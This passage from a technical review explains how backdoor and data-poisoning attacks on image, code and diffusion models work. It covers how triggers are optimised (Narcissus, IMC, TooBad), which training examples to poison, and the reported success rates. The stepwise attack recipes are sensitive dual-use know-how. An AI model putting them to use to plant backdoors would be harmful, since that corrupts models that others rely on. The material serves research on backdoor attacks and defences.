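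These numbers are only illustrative. In Flynn and colleagues' equations, A/C always lies between 1 and 2, and the average score of a matching triggered input rises towards 1, the target value in squared-error training. This ceiling is specific to squared error. For logistic loss, which is more common for classifiers, they prove only that h eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α, so the push from a matching trigger could keep growing slowly.

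In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) had already proved a version of the claim that stronger triggers work better, for attacks that use the same trigger in training and testing. Their theory covers many kinds of classifier. They call an attack successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink at least as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

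They show that an attack succeeds when the triggered examples lie far from the clean ones, where clean examples are rare. The model can then learn one rule for that region and another for everywhere else. A longer shift moves the triggered examples further away, which helps on both clean and triggered inputs. For a shift of a given length, the best direction is where clean examples thin out fastest. For bell-shaped data, this is again the direction of least variance, so the two theories agree on direction despite using different methods.

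Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum trigger strength. For bell-shaped data and a fixed poison fraction, the square of the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be only about 1.4 times as long.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction succeeds however small it is. They use this to explain why triggers that people can't see can work, since photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In the linear model of Flynn and colleagues, however, a vanishingly small trigger has a vanishingly small effect, because the penalty on weights limits h even where the data don't vary. The result of Wang and colleagues therefore requires a classifier flexible enough to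 react sharply to a tiny change.

Wang and colleagues' experiments support their result on strength better than their result on direction. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a corner patch from 15 to 30, on the 0 to 255 scale, increased attack success from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90% to 93%, as Flynn and colleagues would expect. To test direction, Wang and colleagues simulated two clouds of points in two dimensions and found that the attack worked best when the trigger pointed at right angles to the line between them. But that was also the direction of least variance, so the simulation can't show whether the angle or the low variance made the attack work better.

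### Mismatched triggers in practice

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch directly by varying the strength of the training trigger and the test trigger separately. They used seven kinds of attack on four image datasets, and adjusted strength through properties such as the trigger's opacity, size or amount of distortion. Success generally rose with the strength of the test trigger, but it rose and then fell as the training trigger became stronger.

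A backdoor works more often when the attacker uses a stronger trigger than the one in the training data, as Chen and colleagues did with their glasses, and less often when the attacker uses a weaker one. A network trained with the square patch at 0.4 opacity responded to the same faint patch 67.66% of the time and to a solid one 96.54% of the time. A network trained with a solid patch responded to a solid patch 99.65% of the time and to one at 0.7 opacity 91.62% of the time.

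The same was true of physical triggers. Lin and colleagues photographed stickers of different sizes and sheets of translucent pink plastic, then tested the photos on networks trained with digital triggers. The attacks worked when the physical trigger was stronger than the digital one and failed when it was weaker.

These results match those of Flynn and colleagues on the rise and fall, and on clean accuracy, which was slightly lower with weak training triggers. They differ on where the peak lies. In the linear model, the data and the poison determine the strength at which h peaks, regardless of which test trigger the attacker plans to use. Lin and colleagues found the highest success roughly where the training and test triggers matched, so the peak moved with the test trigger. A deep network may learn to recognise a particular opacity, which a linear classifier can't do.

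An attacker who doesn't know how opaque the trigger patch will be in use can poison the training data with patches at more than one opacity. With 10% of the training set poisoned, the best attack trained on a single opacity had an average success rate of 84.67% across the test opacities, but only 10.61% at the worst one. When half the poisoned images carried the patch at 0.7 opacity and half at 0.1, the average rose to 99.08% and the worst case to 92.77%. Patches below 0.3 opacity were too faint to plant a backdoor on their own.

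A stronger test trigger doesn't help if it no longer resembles the one in the training data. When Lin and colleagues enlarged trigger patches for testing, some failed to activate the backdoor on larger pictures. They attribute this to the small overlap between the enlarged patches and the smaller versions used in training. The problem was worse for a ring than for a fan-shaped flower.

Moving a trigger can have the same effect. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that attack success was sensitive to changes in the trigger's position or appearance after training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports the same for a three-by-three-pixel black-and-grey square. *Lilith* (2026) notes that a backdoor can respond to inexact copies of its trigger, but that researchers still don't understand well how different a copy can be.

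## How are trigger patterns generated by optimisation?

An attacker who picks a trigger by hand has to guess which pattern a network will learn quickly. Optimisation replaces the guess with a calculation. Training adjusts a classifier's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. To compute a trigger, the attacker keeps the weights of a trained classifier fixed and adjusts the trigger's pixels in the same way. In its simplest form, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

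Σ L(f(x + δ), t), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here δ is the whole trigger (the αv of earlier formulas), t is the target label, L is the loss, f is the trained classifier, and the sum runs over a set of images x. The limit ε keeps the trigger faint. After each adjustment, the attacker cuts any pixel of δ that exceeds ε back to the limit. The method relies on changing pixel values by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words, so text triggers need a different kind of search.

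Optimising a trigger is difficult because the trigger must work on the victim's poisoned model, f, which doesn't exist until the attacker has chosen the trigger and the victim has trained on the poisoned data. Every method therefore needs a substitute for f, and what the attacker must know depends largely on that substitute.

### Exciting chosen neurons

The oldest method, TrojanNN (2017), starts from a trained network. The attacker fixes the trigger's shape and position and chooses a few neurons deep in the network. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment described above, then changes the pattern until those neurons respond strongly to it. Accounts differ on how the attacker chooses the neurons. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) describes them as the most connected neurons in the second-to-last layer, while *TrojanZoo*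 describes them as neurons that clean inputs rarely activate.

The attacker then retrains the network so that a strong response from those neurons leads to the target label. Retraining does not require the original training data, because the attacker can compute substitute images from the network itself. Because the victim receives the network already altered, the method has no poison fraction comparable with that of an attack that adds images to someone else's dataset.

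TrojanNN is based on the idea that a trigger works better if it uses neurons that clean images leave idle. *TrojanZoo* tested this by comparing the most active neurons for clean and triggered images, on a scale from 0 (the same neurons) to 1 (no overlap). An unpoisoned network scored 0.03, a TrojanNN network 0.61, and a network trained with the arbitrary BadNets patch 0.59. *TrojanZoo* concludes that the idea is generally sound, since stronger attacks tended to score higher. However, given the BadNets score, training on triggered images seems to produce nearly all of the separation, whether or not the attacker designed the trigger for it.

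### Universal adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that an unpoisoned model misclassifies it. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single alteration that has this effect on many inputs. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, used one as a trigger.

An attacker can compute a trigger from a trained classifier f and a set of images from one class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the goal as a faint perturbation v for which f(x + v) = t for every image x in the set, where t is the target class. An algorithm takes each image in turn, finds a small change that moves it to the boundary between its own class and the target class, and combines these changes into v. The attacker then adds v to some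 training images and gives them the target label, and the victim trains on them.

Liao and colleagues considered attackers ranging from those who know both the training data and the model to those who know neither. The least informed attackers collect similar data to train a surrogate model, or adapt a public network to the same task. Their attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time with about 1% of the training data poisoned, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. These figures cover both a fixed repeating pattern and the computed perturbation, so they don't show how much the computation helped.

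A perturbation this faint also has to reach the model intact. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, such triggers work only on digital images, unlike the glasses that Chen and colleagues used.

Li and colleagues studied attackers who supply only part of the training data, and computed two triggers with CLIP as the surrogate. One is a universal perturbation aimed at the target class. The other is optimised without using the target class. Its objective is to make CLIP's internal representations of any two triggered images as similar as possible, and the representation of each triggered image as different as possible from that of the same image without the trigger. This makes the trigger the most noticeable feature of any image it is added to.

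On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the universal perturbation, which is aimed at the target class, succeeded 98.4% of the time on one network. The untargeted trigger, which only has to be conspicuous to a network, succeeded 98.8% of the time, so aiming at the target class brought no advantage in this test. The BadNets patch reached 87.8% and a blended picture 82.5%. An attacker can also reuse the untargeted trigger for any label, but must recalculate the universal perturbation for each one.

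### Exaggerating the target class

A perturbation that pushes images over a decision boundary depends on where the boundary lies, which depends on all the classes. Clean-label attackers who perturbed their poisoned images also needed a model trained on every class. This is a problem for an attacker who contributes photographs of their own face to a face-recognition dataset and may not know who else is in it.

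*Narcissus* avoids this by computing the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Its objective is the simple one above, with x limited to those images. The classifier already labels most of them correctly, but the loss can still fall if it becomes more confident. If the target class is birds, the optimisation therefore finds a pattern that strengthens the classifier's prediction of "bird" on pictures of birds. Geometrically, the trigger points towards the inside of the target class. When added to a picture of a truck, it supplies features that the classifier already associates with birds.

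The attack has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate on public images from the same general field, none of them from the victim's classes, then train it briefly on examples of the target class.
2. Start with an empty trigger and adjust it by gradient descent, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale.
3. Add the trigger to a few target-class images and leave their labels correct.
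4. At test time, add the trigger at three times its original strength.

The table compares the results with those from a BadNets patch with false labels and from Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, all at the same poison count.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | *Narcissus* | BadNets, false labels | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 88.12% | 3.21% |
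| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 0.00% | 0.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 0.39% | 1.72% |

According to the paper, just three poisoned photographs are enough because faces vary less than general photographs, which makes it easier to find a pattern that represents one person, and because the larger pictures leave more room for the trigger.

The extra training in step 1 helps only when it is short. The CIFAR-10 attack succeeded 85.88% of the time without it, 97.36% with five rounds (the figure in the table), and 83.80% with 15 rounds. After too many rounds, the surrogate already classifies the target-class images so confidently that the loss is close to zero, and optimising the trigger can barely reduce it further.

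Tripling the trigger at test time probably accounts for a good part of the attack's success. In *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the 25-image attack on CIFAR-10 without the tripling and measured a success rate of 47.86%. Their network and target class may have differed from the original ones, so the tripling may not explain the whole gap.

For physical objects, *Narcissus* confines the trigger to an 8-by-8-pixel square. It computes the trigger by minimising the average loss over versions of the square that are randomly moved, rotated and changed in hue, so the trigger doesn't depend on a camera recording every pixel exactly. It also drops the tripling, because nobody can control how strongly a camera will register a printed pattern.

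### Optimising the trigger and the model together

An attacker who supplies the finished model doesn't need a substitute for it, and can change trigger and model at the same time. *TrojanZoo* writes the problem of such an attacker as a single objective, minimised over both the trigger r and the weights θ:

E[ L(f_θ(x with r), t) + λ·L(f_θ(x), y) ]

E is the average over the training data. The first term is small when the model gives triggered inputs the target label t, and the second is small when it gives clean inputs their true label y. λ sets the balance between the two terms. With a *fixed* trigger, the attacker chooses r by hand and optimises only θ, as in BadNets. With a *partly optimised* trigger, the attacker computes some of r beforehand, as TrojanNN does with the pattern but not the position. With a *jointly optimised* trigger, the attacker optimises r and θ together throughout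 training.

Joint methods were rare when the *TrojanZoo* benchmark first appeared. Of the 12 attacks in its 2020 version, seven used a fixed trigger, three partly optimised it and two fully optimised it. Two of the three partly optimised attacks adjusted the trigger to look natural, for instance like a reflection in a window, rather than to make it stronger. LIRA, a joint method from 2021, was also designed mainly to make the trigger invisible to people.

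The benchmark's main joint attack is Input-Model Co-optimisation, or IMC. The table compares it with a fixed trigger and a partly optimised one. At 80% transparency, a pixel under the trigger keeps 80% of its original value. The ImageNet tests used only ten classes, so a success rate of about 10% is no better than chance.

| Dataset and trigger | Fixed (BadNets) | Partly optimised (TrojanNN) | Jointly optimised (IMC) |
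|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3×3 pixels, 80% transparent | 72.4% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 3×3 pixels, 80% transparent | 64.5% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| ImageNet, 3×3 pixels, opaque | 90.0% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet, 7×7 pixels, 80% transparent | 11.4% | 11.6% | 96.6% |

Optimisation adds less than nine percentage points when the trigger is opaque. An attack that uses a faint trigger on larger pictures works only with joint optimisation.

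These attacks differ in more than their triggers, so *TrojanZoo* also compares three versions of BadNets that differ only in how the attacker sets the pattern. At 90% transparency, joint optimisation improved success by more than 60% over the fixed pattern.

Even so, an attacker who controls training can evidently make a faint trigger work on easy data without improving the trigger itself. The Latent Backdoor attack keeps its trigger fixed and trains the network to represent triggered images internally as it represents the target class. With the same 80% transparent patch, it reached 100% on CIFAR-10 but only 11.4% on ImageNet.

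The benchmark's experiments with single-pixel triggers support this. A single pixel leaves little to design besides its position and colour. Yet with the pixel fully opaque and the loss of clean accuracy held to 5% or less, IMC succeeded 99.7% of the time and many of the simpler attacks exceeded 95%, though the reflection attack reached only 77.7%.

The figures in the table also come from runs in which the attacker controlled how training mixed clean and triggered images, putting each triggered image in the same batch as its clean original. *TrojanZoo* repeated the test with triggered images mixed into the dataset at a rate of 0.01, which is closer to what a victim would do. Success fell from 72.4% to 59.3% for BadNets, from 91.5% to 72.2% for TrojanNN and from 100.0% to 92.0% for IMC. The three attacks ranked in the same order, but the IMC attacker was still adjusting the model and trigger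 together, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

### Simulating the victim

Data suppliers can imitate joint optimisation by training a surrogate model on data they have poisoned. Huynh and colleagues did this for clean-label attacks on image classifiers. A second neural network, the generator, computes a different faint trigger pattern for each image.

The method alternates between two updates. In one, the surrogate trains on a small batch of images in which some of the target-class pictures carry the current trigger, just as the victim's model would. In the other, the surrogate stays fixed while the generator changes to improve the trigger. The generator's objective has three parts:

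- the surrogate should assign triggered images to the target class
- the pattern should be small
- a separate, unpoisoned classifier should still give triggered images their true labels.

Some defences look for fine detail in the pattern, so a filter also removes it. When the process ends, the attacker discards the surrogate, uses the generator to poison the real dataset, and hands it over.

The alternation matters because a network that has trained on the trigger responds to it differently from one that hasn't. The generator did worse when Huynh and colleagues instead trained it against a fixed, clean surrogate.

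The attack succeeded 97.73% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.84% on CelebA (a collection of celebrity photographs) and 83.78% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, with 5% of the training set poisoned and pixel changes of at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. On CIFAR-10, that 5% amounts to half of the target class.

The attack was weaker when Huynh and colleagues poisoned only 25 images and raised the pixel limit to 16, but it still succeeded 72.31% of the time, compared with 47.86% for the unamplified version of *Narcissus*. However, this attacker has the victim's whole training set, while the *Narcissus* attacker needs to see only the target class and some public images.

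A single generator can also produce triggers for every target class if it is given the target label along with the image. This version succeeded 99.07% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

### Triggers for diffusion models

A diffusion model produces pictures rather than labels. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, often in a thousand steps, until a picture remains. In training, it learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to real pictures. A backdoor attacker adds a trigger to the starting noise, and the backdoored model turns that noise into a picture the attacker chose.

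Earlier attackers used arbitrary triggers such as a stop sign. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, noticed that some triggers worked better than others under identical training. They reasoned that a clean model which starts from triggered noise will produce *something*, usually a spoiled image, and that backdoor training has to move this output to the target. The closer it is to begin with, the less the weights have to change. They therefore look for the trigger δ that minimises

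E ‖ a(t)·x* + b(t)·z − M(z + δ, t) ‖²

where x* is the target picture and z is random noise. The first two terms give the target with the amount of noise that belongs to step t, where a(t) and b(t) are the shares of picture and noise. M(z + δ, t) is what the clean model has made of the triggered noise by the same step. The average covers random steps and random noise, so the calculation needs no training pictures. It does need the victim's model or another diffusion model in its place.

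Two limits keep the trigger hidden. No element may exceed 0.15, and only the largest fifth of the elements may differ from zero.

On CIFAR-10, with a picture of a hat as the target, Truong and Le compared their trigger with the stop sign used in an earlier attack, VillanDiffusion, and the computed trigger used in another, UIBDiffusion. The poison fraction is the share of poisoned pictures in the data used to fine-tune (further train) an existing model.

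| Poison fraction | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | *TooBad* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

The new trigger needed about a tenth as much poisoned data to reach roughly the same success rate as the stop sign. With 5% of the data poisoned, its success rate approached 100% after three to five passes through the data, while the other attacks took more than 30 passes even with 10% poisoned. Computing the trigger took about five minutes, compared with two hours for 50 passes of fine-tuning. Results were similar when the target was a cat or a stop sign.

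*TooBad* reduced the amount of poisoned data needed by less on another type of diffusion model, which is harder to backdoor. On this type, the earlier attacks failed completely when less than 50% of the training data was poisoned, while *TooBad* succeeded 69% of the time with 25% poisoned.

UIBDiffusion also optimises its trigger, but against an image classifier rather than a diffusion model, and mainly to make the trigger hard to see. With 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned, this trigger did worse than an ordinary stop sign. Optimisation strengthens a trigger only if the objective resembles what the victim's model will have to learn.

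Some of the improvement over the stop sign may come from *TooBad* spreading its trigger over the whole image, whereas VillanDiffusion inserts its trigger as a patch. The attacker in this experiment also does the fine-tuning, with a modified training procedure, and then publishes the finished model. A low poison fraction saves this attacker time and keeps the ordinary pictures good, but no outside auditor sees the poisoned data. The figures don't show that someone who merely contributed 0.2% of another company's training pictures would succeed.

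### Is it the poison or the pattern?

Many of these methods can produce a pattern that already pushes a clean model towards the target class. Such a pattern is an adversarial example, which the attacker could use without poisoning any training data. Its high success rate in a poisoned model is therefore weak evidence of how much poison a backdoor needs.

The clean-model baseline shows how far the objection applies, but only some papers, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, report it. Huynh and colleagues provide the most informative test because they measured the baseline with and without the part of their objective that protects the unpoisoned classifier. In every case, the surrogate was the first network in the table.

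| Victim's network | Unprotected, no poison | Unprotected, 5% poison | Protected, no poison | Protected, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 91.29% | 94.72% | 6.60% | 97.73% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.54% | 93.91% | 13.66% | 98.70% |
| VGG13 | 79.81% | 93.17% | 4.61% | 97.10% |

Without the protective term, the generator learned to make adversarial examples, and poisoning half the target class added 1 to 13 percentage points to the success rate. With the term, the poison accounted for 85 to 92 points, and total success rose. The objection therefore holds for the unprotected trigger, but a strong optimised trigger doesn't have to be an adversarial example.

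Subtracting the baseline can also understate the poison's effect, since a trigger that already works 91% of the time can gain at most nine points. Another measure is the share of baseline failures that poisoning turned into successes. This share is about 39% for the unprotected trigger on PreActResNet18, and more than 99% for the trigger that Huang and colleagues computed for each image, whose success rate poisoning raised from 74.82% to 99.91%.

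It is harder to tell whether the *Narcissus* trigger would fool a clean network. The trigger is designed to point towards the target class, and Huynh and colleagues call the approach "quite similar to adversarial attack". *Narcissus* reports success rates of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet in a column headed "Clean", but doesn't make clear whether the trigger was present. It probably wasn't, because the rates look like ordinary error rates. The clean CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.41% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.49% of images would land in the target class without a trigger. The same calculation gives 0.18% for Tiny-ImageNet.

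The repeat experiments by Huynh and colleagues allow a rough estimate instead. Without amplification, the *Narcissus* trigger succeeded 47.86% of the time with 25 poisoned images and a pixel limit of 16, and 89.09% of the time with 5% poison and a limit of 10. The first trigger's baseline was probably no higher than 47.86%, and the fainter trigger's baseline should have been lower still. If so, poisoning accounted for at least 41 percentage points of the 89.09% success rate. The same estimate can't be made for the 97.36% in the original paper, because amplifying the trigger threefold could have raised the baseline substantially.

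The other methods differ in how much their triggers affect clean models. The universal perturbation of Liao and colleagues is an adversarial perturbation by construction, and their main success rates combine the adversarial effect with that of the backdoor. *TrojanZoo* states that its single-pixel triggers work on backdoored models but not on clean ones, though it gives no success rate for the clean ones. The untargeted CLIP trigger of Li and colleagues should have a low success rate on clean models, since its objective favours no particular label.

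Truong and Le deliberately design their trigger to have some effect on the clean model before any poisoning, and the lowest poison fraction they test is 0.1%. A clean model trained on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to produce one particular picture of a hat, however good the trigger, so most of the success probably comes from the backdoor training. Testing the trigger on a model trained with no poisoned data would confirm this.

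The distinction affects which defences might help the victim. Huynh and colleagues point out that standard defences against adversarial examples can weaken the unprotected trigger. Cleaning the training data would do little against a trigger that needs no poisoned data.

### Why there are few algorithms

Nearly all of these methods use gradient descent to improve the trigger against a differentiable model, meaning one for which a computer can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Defenders run much the same search to recover a trigger from a model they suspect has a backdoor. New attacks mostly change the objective or the surrogate, which is the model the attacker uses in place of the victim's. Other changes are limited by the need for a surrogate, uncertain transfer to the victim's model and the computation required.

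Public images and models such as CLIP have made surrogates easier to obtain, but the most capable methods still need the most access. In IMC, the attacker controls the victim's model, and Huynh and colleagues train their generator on the victim's data.

A trigger computed on one network, the surrogate, also has to work on the victim's network, which the attacker may never see. *Narcissus* transferred well between three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, with success rates from 82.05% to 100.00% over the nine pairings of surrogate and victim. The most accurate surrogate gave the best results whatever network the victim used. Huynh and colleagues had similar success with ordinary image networks, but on their ten-class ImageNet data, success fell to 23.11% when the victim used a transformer, a newer type of network. They attribute this to the small dataset, since 13,000 images may be too few to train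 a transformer. On CelebA, with more than 160,000 images, the success rate against the same kind of network was 99.77%.

Fitting a backdoor more closely to one model can make it transfer less well to other tasks. *TrojanZoo* backdoored networks on ImageNet and then reused them for CIFAR-10. The plain BadNets patch still worked 77.0% of the time, TrojanNN 26.9%, and IMC, which uses joint optimisation, only 14.3%. The paper suggests that the strongest attacks fit their training data too closely. But when the victim retrained the whole network without changing the dataset, 88.7% of IMC's triggers still worked, compared with 30.4% for BadNets.

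*Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* lists heavy computation as a drawback of methods that send gradients back through a network. The computation is modest when the model already exists, and *TooBad* takes five minutes. Training a surrogate takes far more computation, and methods that alternate between trigger and surrogate have to repeat that training whenever the attack changes. *Narcissus* splits the surrogate's training into two stages for this reason. An attacker who wants a new target class can keep the result of the long first stage and repeat only the short second one.

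Optimising a trigger takes computation that a hand-made patch does not need, so it is worthwhile mainly for attackers who can poison only a few examples, must leave the labels correct, or need a trigger so faint that an arbitrary pattern would not work.

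## Does it matter which training examples carry the trigger?

Most attackers choose at random which training examples carry the trigger. Choosing more carefully typically achieves the same success rate with a quarter to a half fewer poisoned examples when those examples have false labels, and it helps more when the labels have to stay correct. Attackers who also redraw the poisoned images pixel by pixel have cut the number about tenfold, though only on small tasks.

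### Why examples contribute unequally

In training, each example pushes the model towards the label attached to it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the push on that label's score is

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives the label. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the labels are correct. If the model gives a clear photograph of a bird a probability of 0.99 from its looks alone, the push is only 0.01, and training has almost nothing to gain from the trigger. A blurred bird with a probability of 0.6 pushes forty times as hard, and the trigger is one of the few features that can close the gap.

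The formula is less useful when the labels are false. Almost every candidate, such as a truck labelled "bird", then has a p near zero and pushes hard. The candidates differ in how much of that push goes into the trigger and how much goes into the rest of the picture. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this way but doesn't measure the two parts separately. Each selection method is in effect a guess about which examples put the most into the trigger.

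### Searching by trial attack

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, guessed that the most useful poisoned examples are the ones a network has trouble retaining. They counted forgetting events, in which the network gives a poisoned example the attacker's label at one step of training and a different label at the next. In a test on CIFAR-10, with one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones, 66.1% of the poisoned images had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one, and 16.9% had at least two.

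They then removed more and more of the poisoned images. Random removal lowered the attack's success rate from the start. When they removed the least forgotten images first, the rate hardly changed until 40% were gone, then fell somewhat between 40% and 60%, and quickly after that. The network had never forgotten any of the first 60% removed, so the attack needs some of those images too, although the forgotten ones matter most.

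The obvious next step would be to poison a very large pool and keep the images that the network forgets most often. This doesn't work well, because a network that sees more poison learns the trigger sooner, and the number of images it forgets more than once stays about the same. Xia and colleagues therefore search with small pools, in a method they call the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy:

1. Add the trigger to a random set of images, as many as the attacker can afford to poison.
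2. Train a network from scratch on the clean and poisoned images, counting the forgetting events of each poisoned one.
3. Discard the half with the fewest events and replace them with new random images.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.

The trigger was a picture blended into each image at 15% opacity. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 47% to 75% as many selected images as random ones to reach the same success rate. On ten classes from ImageNet, it needed 68% to 74% as many. Xia and colleagues compared the best of three searches with the best of 30 random draws, which took the same total computing time, so the saving isn't due to an unlucky random draw.

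The saving varied more when the victim's network or training settings differed from those used in the search, ranging from 14% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 9% to 49% on the ImageNet classes.

The search tended to select images from classes that resemble the target. When the target was "truck", automobiles were the largest group. To test whether the classes explained the result, Xia and colleagues drew random images in the same class proportions. Attacks using these images succeeded 95.8% of the time on average, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary random draw, so the advantage must come from the individual images. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses the same search with other measures of importance, such as the network's confidence in each poisoned example.

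### Selecting without a trial attack

The search requires ten complete training runs, and the images it finds are partly specific to the attacker's training settings. Li and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper on choosing examples that such images lose some of their advantage when the victim crops, rotates or recolours the training images differently than the attacker did.

Their alternative, the Proxy attack-Free Strategy, involves no trial attack. An ordinary network already trained on clean images extracts each candidate's features with and without the trigger, and the attacker measures how similar the two sets of features are. If a truck's features hardly change when the trigger is added, the altered image will be hard for the victim's network to distinguish from clean trucks, so the network must rely on the trigger to fit the label "bird".

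Similarity helps an attacker rule out bad candidates for poisoning, but not pick the best ones. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the 500 most similar candidates worked much better than the 500 least similar, but worse than 500 random ones. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to a lack of variety, since the most similar candidates also resembled one another. When they drew 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar, the attack worked better than when they drew from all the candidates.

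Li and colleagues tested their method for choosing which examples to poison on CIFAR-10, using 72 combinations of trigger, network and image processing. It beat random choice in all of them, by an average of 4.4 percentage points with the BadNets patch and 7.4 with a blended picture. It also beat the search method of Xia and colleagues in 63 of the 72. Selection took 17 seconds, or 562 including training the feature network, compared with 9,150 for the search.

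These comparisons hold the amount of poison fixed, so they don't directly show how much less poison the method needs. Figures from Xia and colleagues allow a rough estimate. When their search replaced the whole pool every round, which amounts to random choice, increasing the poison from 1% to 1.5% raised success from 87.6% to 93.2%. Li and colleagues gained the same 5.6 points with the poison kept at 1%, using the same blending and type of network. This suggests that the method needs about a third less poison. The reduction may be smaller, because Li and colleagues' attack started from a lower success rate, where extra poison usually helps more.

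### Where selection fails

Lee and colleagues tested these methods on models that analyse computer programs, and two of the methods failed on some triggers. Forgetting events were also of little use. Developers usually adapt a pre-trained code model to a new task in three to five passes through the data, compared with 60 in the image experiments by Xia and colleagues, so the model has few chances to forget anything. It forgot no poisoned program more than twice and at most 4.8% of them twice, so nearly all candidates were tied and could not be ranked by their counts.

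Another method, the representation distance score, selects candidates for which the model's output is furthest from the target label. Lee and colleagues tested it on a model that judges whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The trigger, a line of code that never runs and is worded differently each time, appeared in 0.23% of the training examples. The attack succeeded 99.55% of the time when those examples were chosen at random, but only 8.00% of the time when they were selected by the score, which was no better than the clean-model baseline. Lee and colleagues explain that the method selected the pairs whose content most clearly contradicted the attacker's label, which suggests that an example can be hard for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

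The similarity method did very well with triggers of this kind, but only matched the baseline when the trigger was a small rewriting of one number, because a change that small leaves all candidates about equally similar to their originals.

Lee and colleagues propose measuring the trigger's contribution by blanking it out in each poisoned example, or replacing it with something harmless, and recording how much the model's support for the target changes. A large change means the trigger is responsible for the support. They tried this on a model that detects security flaws, using 21,854 training programs and an inserted line of code as the trigger.

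| Poisoned programs | Random choice | Selected by the trigger's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (0.1%) | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| 65 (0.3%) | 89.6% | 93.5% |
| 109 (0.5%) | 92.9% | 97.3% |

The clean-model baseline was 56.7%, so 21 random examples had hardly any effect. The attack did about as well with 65 selected programs as with 109 random ones, so selection reduced the number needed by around 40%.

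The method doesn't always beat random choice. With another inserted statement as the trigger and 65 poisoned programs, it succeeded 71.9% of the time and random choice 84.3%, though results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. Choosing the lowest-scoring examples instead gives better evidence that the score measures something real. With the number-rewriting trigger in 109 programs, the attack succeeded 60.6% of the time with those examples and 84.5% with random ones.

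### Redrawing the poisoned examples

The methods above add the trigger to each chosen example in the usual way. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, also optimise the poisoned images themselves, so the pattern in the training data can differ from the trigger the attacker uses later.

Finding out whether a change to one pixel of a poisoned image helps the attack normally requires retraining the victim's network. Hayase and Oh replace that retraining with a formula based on the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a change to the weights that alters the network's output on one would also alter its output on the other. In an extremely wide network trained on squared error, these pairwise values determine every prediction after training. The attacker can then calculate how each pixel of each poisoned image affects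 the attack's success, and adjust the pixels step by step.

The formula is only an approximation for a real network. Hayase and Oh improved it by calculating the kernel from a network already trained on the clean data. They also chose the starting images one at a time, each time adding the triggered image that most improved the predicted attack. With ten poisoned images, the full method succeeded 72.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% without the pixel adjustments and 12.0% when the adjustments started from random noise.

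The main test used a network trained on about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images to distinguish trucks from deer. The trigger was a pattern of faint stripes, and the attacker wanted the network to classify striped trucks as deer. Without poisoned training data, it did so 5.5% of the time.

| Poisoned images | Random trucks with stripes | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 35.2% |
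| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 79.1% | not tested |
| 300 | 89.3% | not tested |

Thirty optimised images did slightly better than 300 random ones. The reduction in the number of images needed was smaller for a checkered patch, where 30 optimised images reached 65.5% and 100 random ones reached 73.4%.

The stripes in the optimised images were fainter than those of the trigger itself, and they became fainter as the number of poisoned images fell. Hayase and Oh explain this with the case of a single poisoned image. In the kernel model, it shifts the output on a triggered test image by about

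2⟨u, w⟩/‖u‖²

where u is the change that the training pattern makes to the kernel's features, and w is the change that the test trigger makes. Both leave out whatever the clean data already account for. The product ⟨u, w⟩ is large when the two changes point the same way. Halving u halves the product but quarters the denominator, so the shift doubles.

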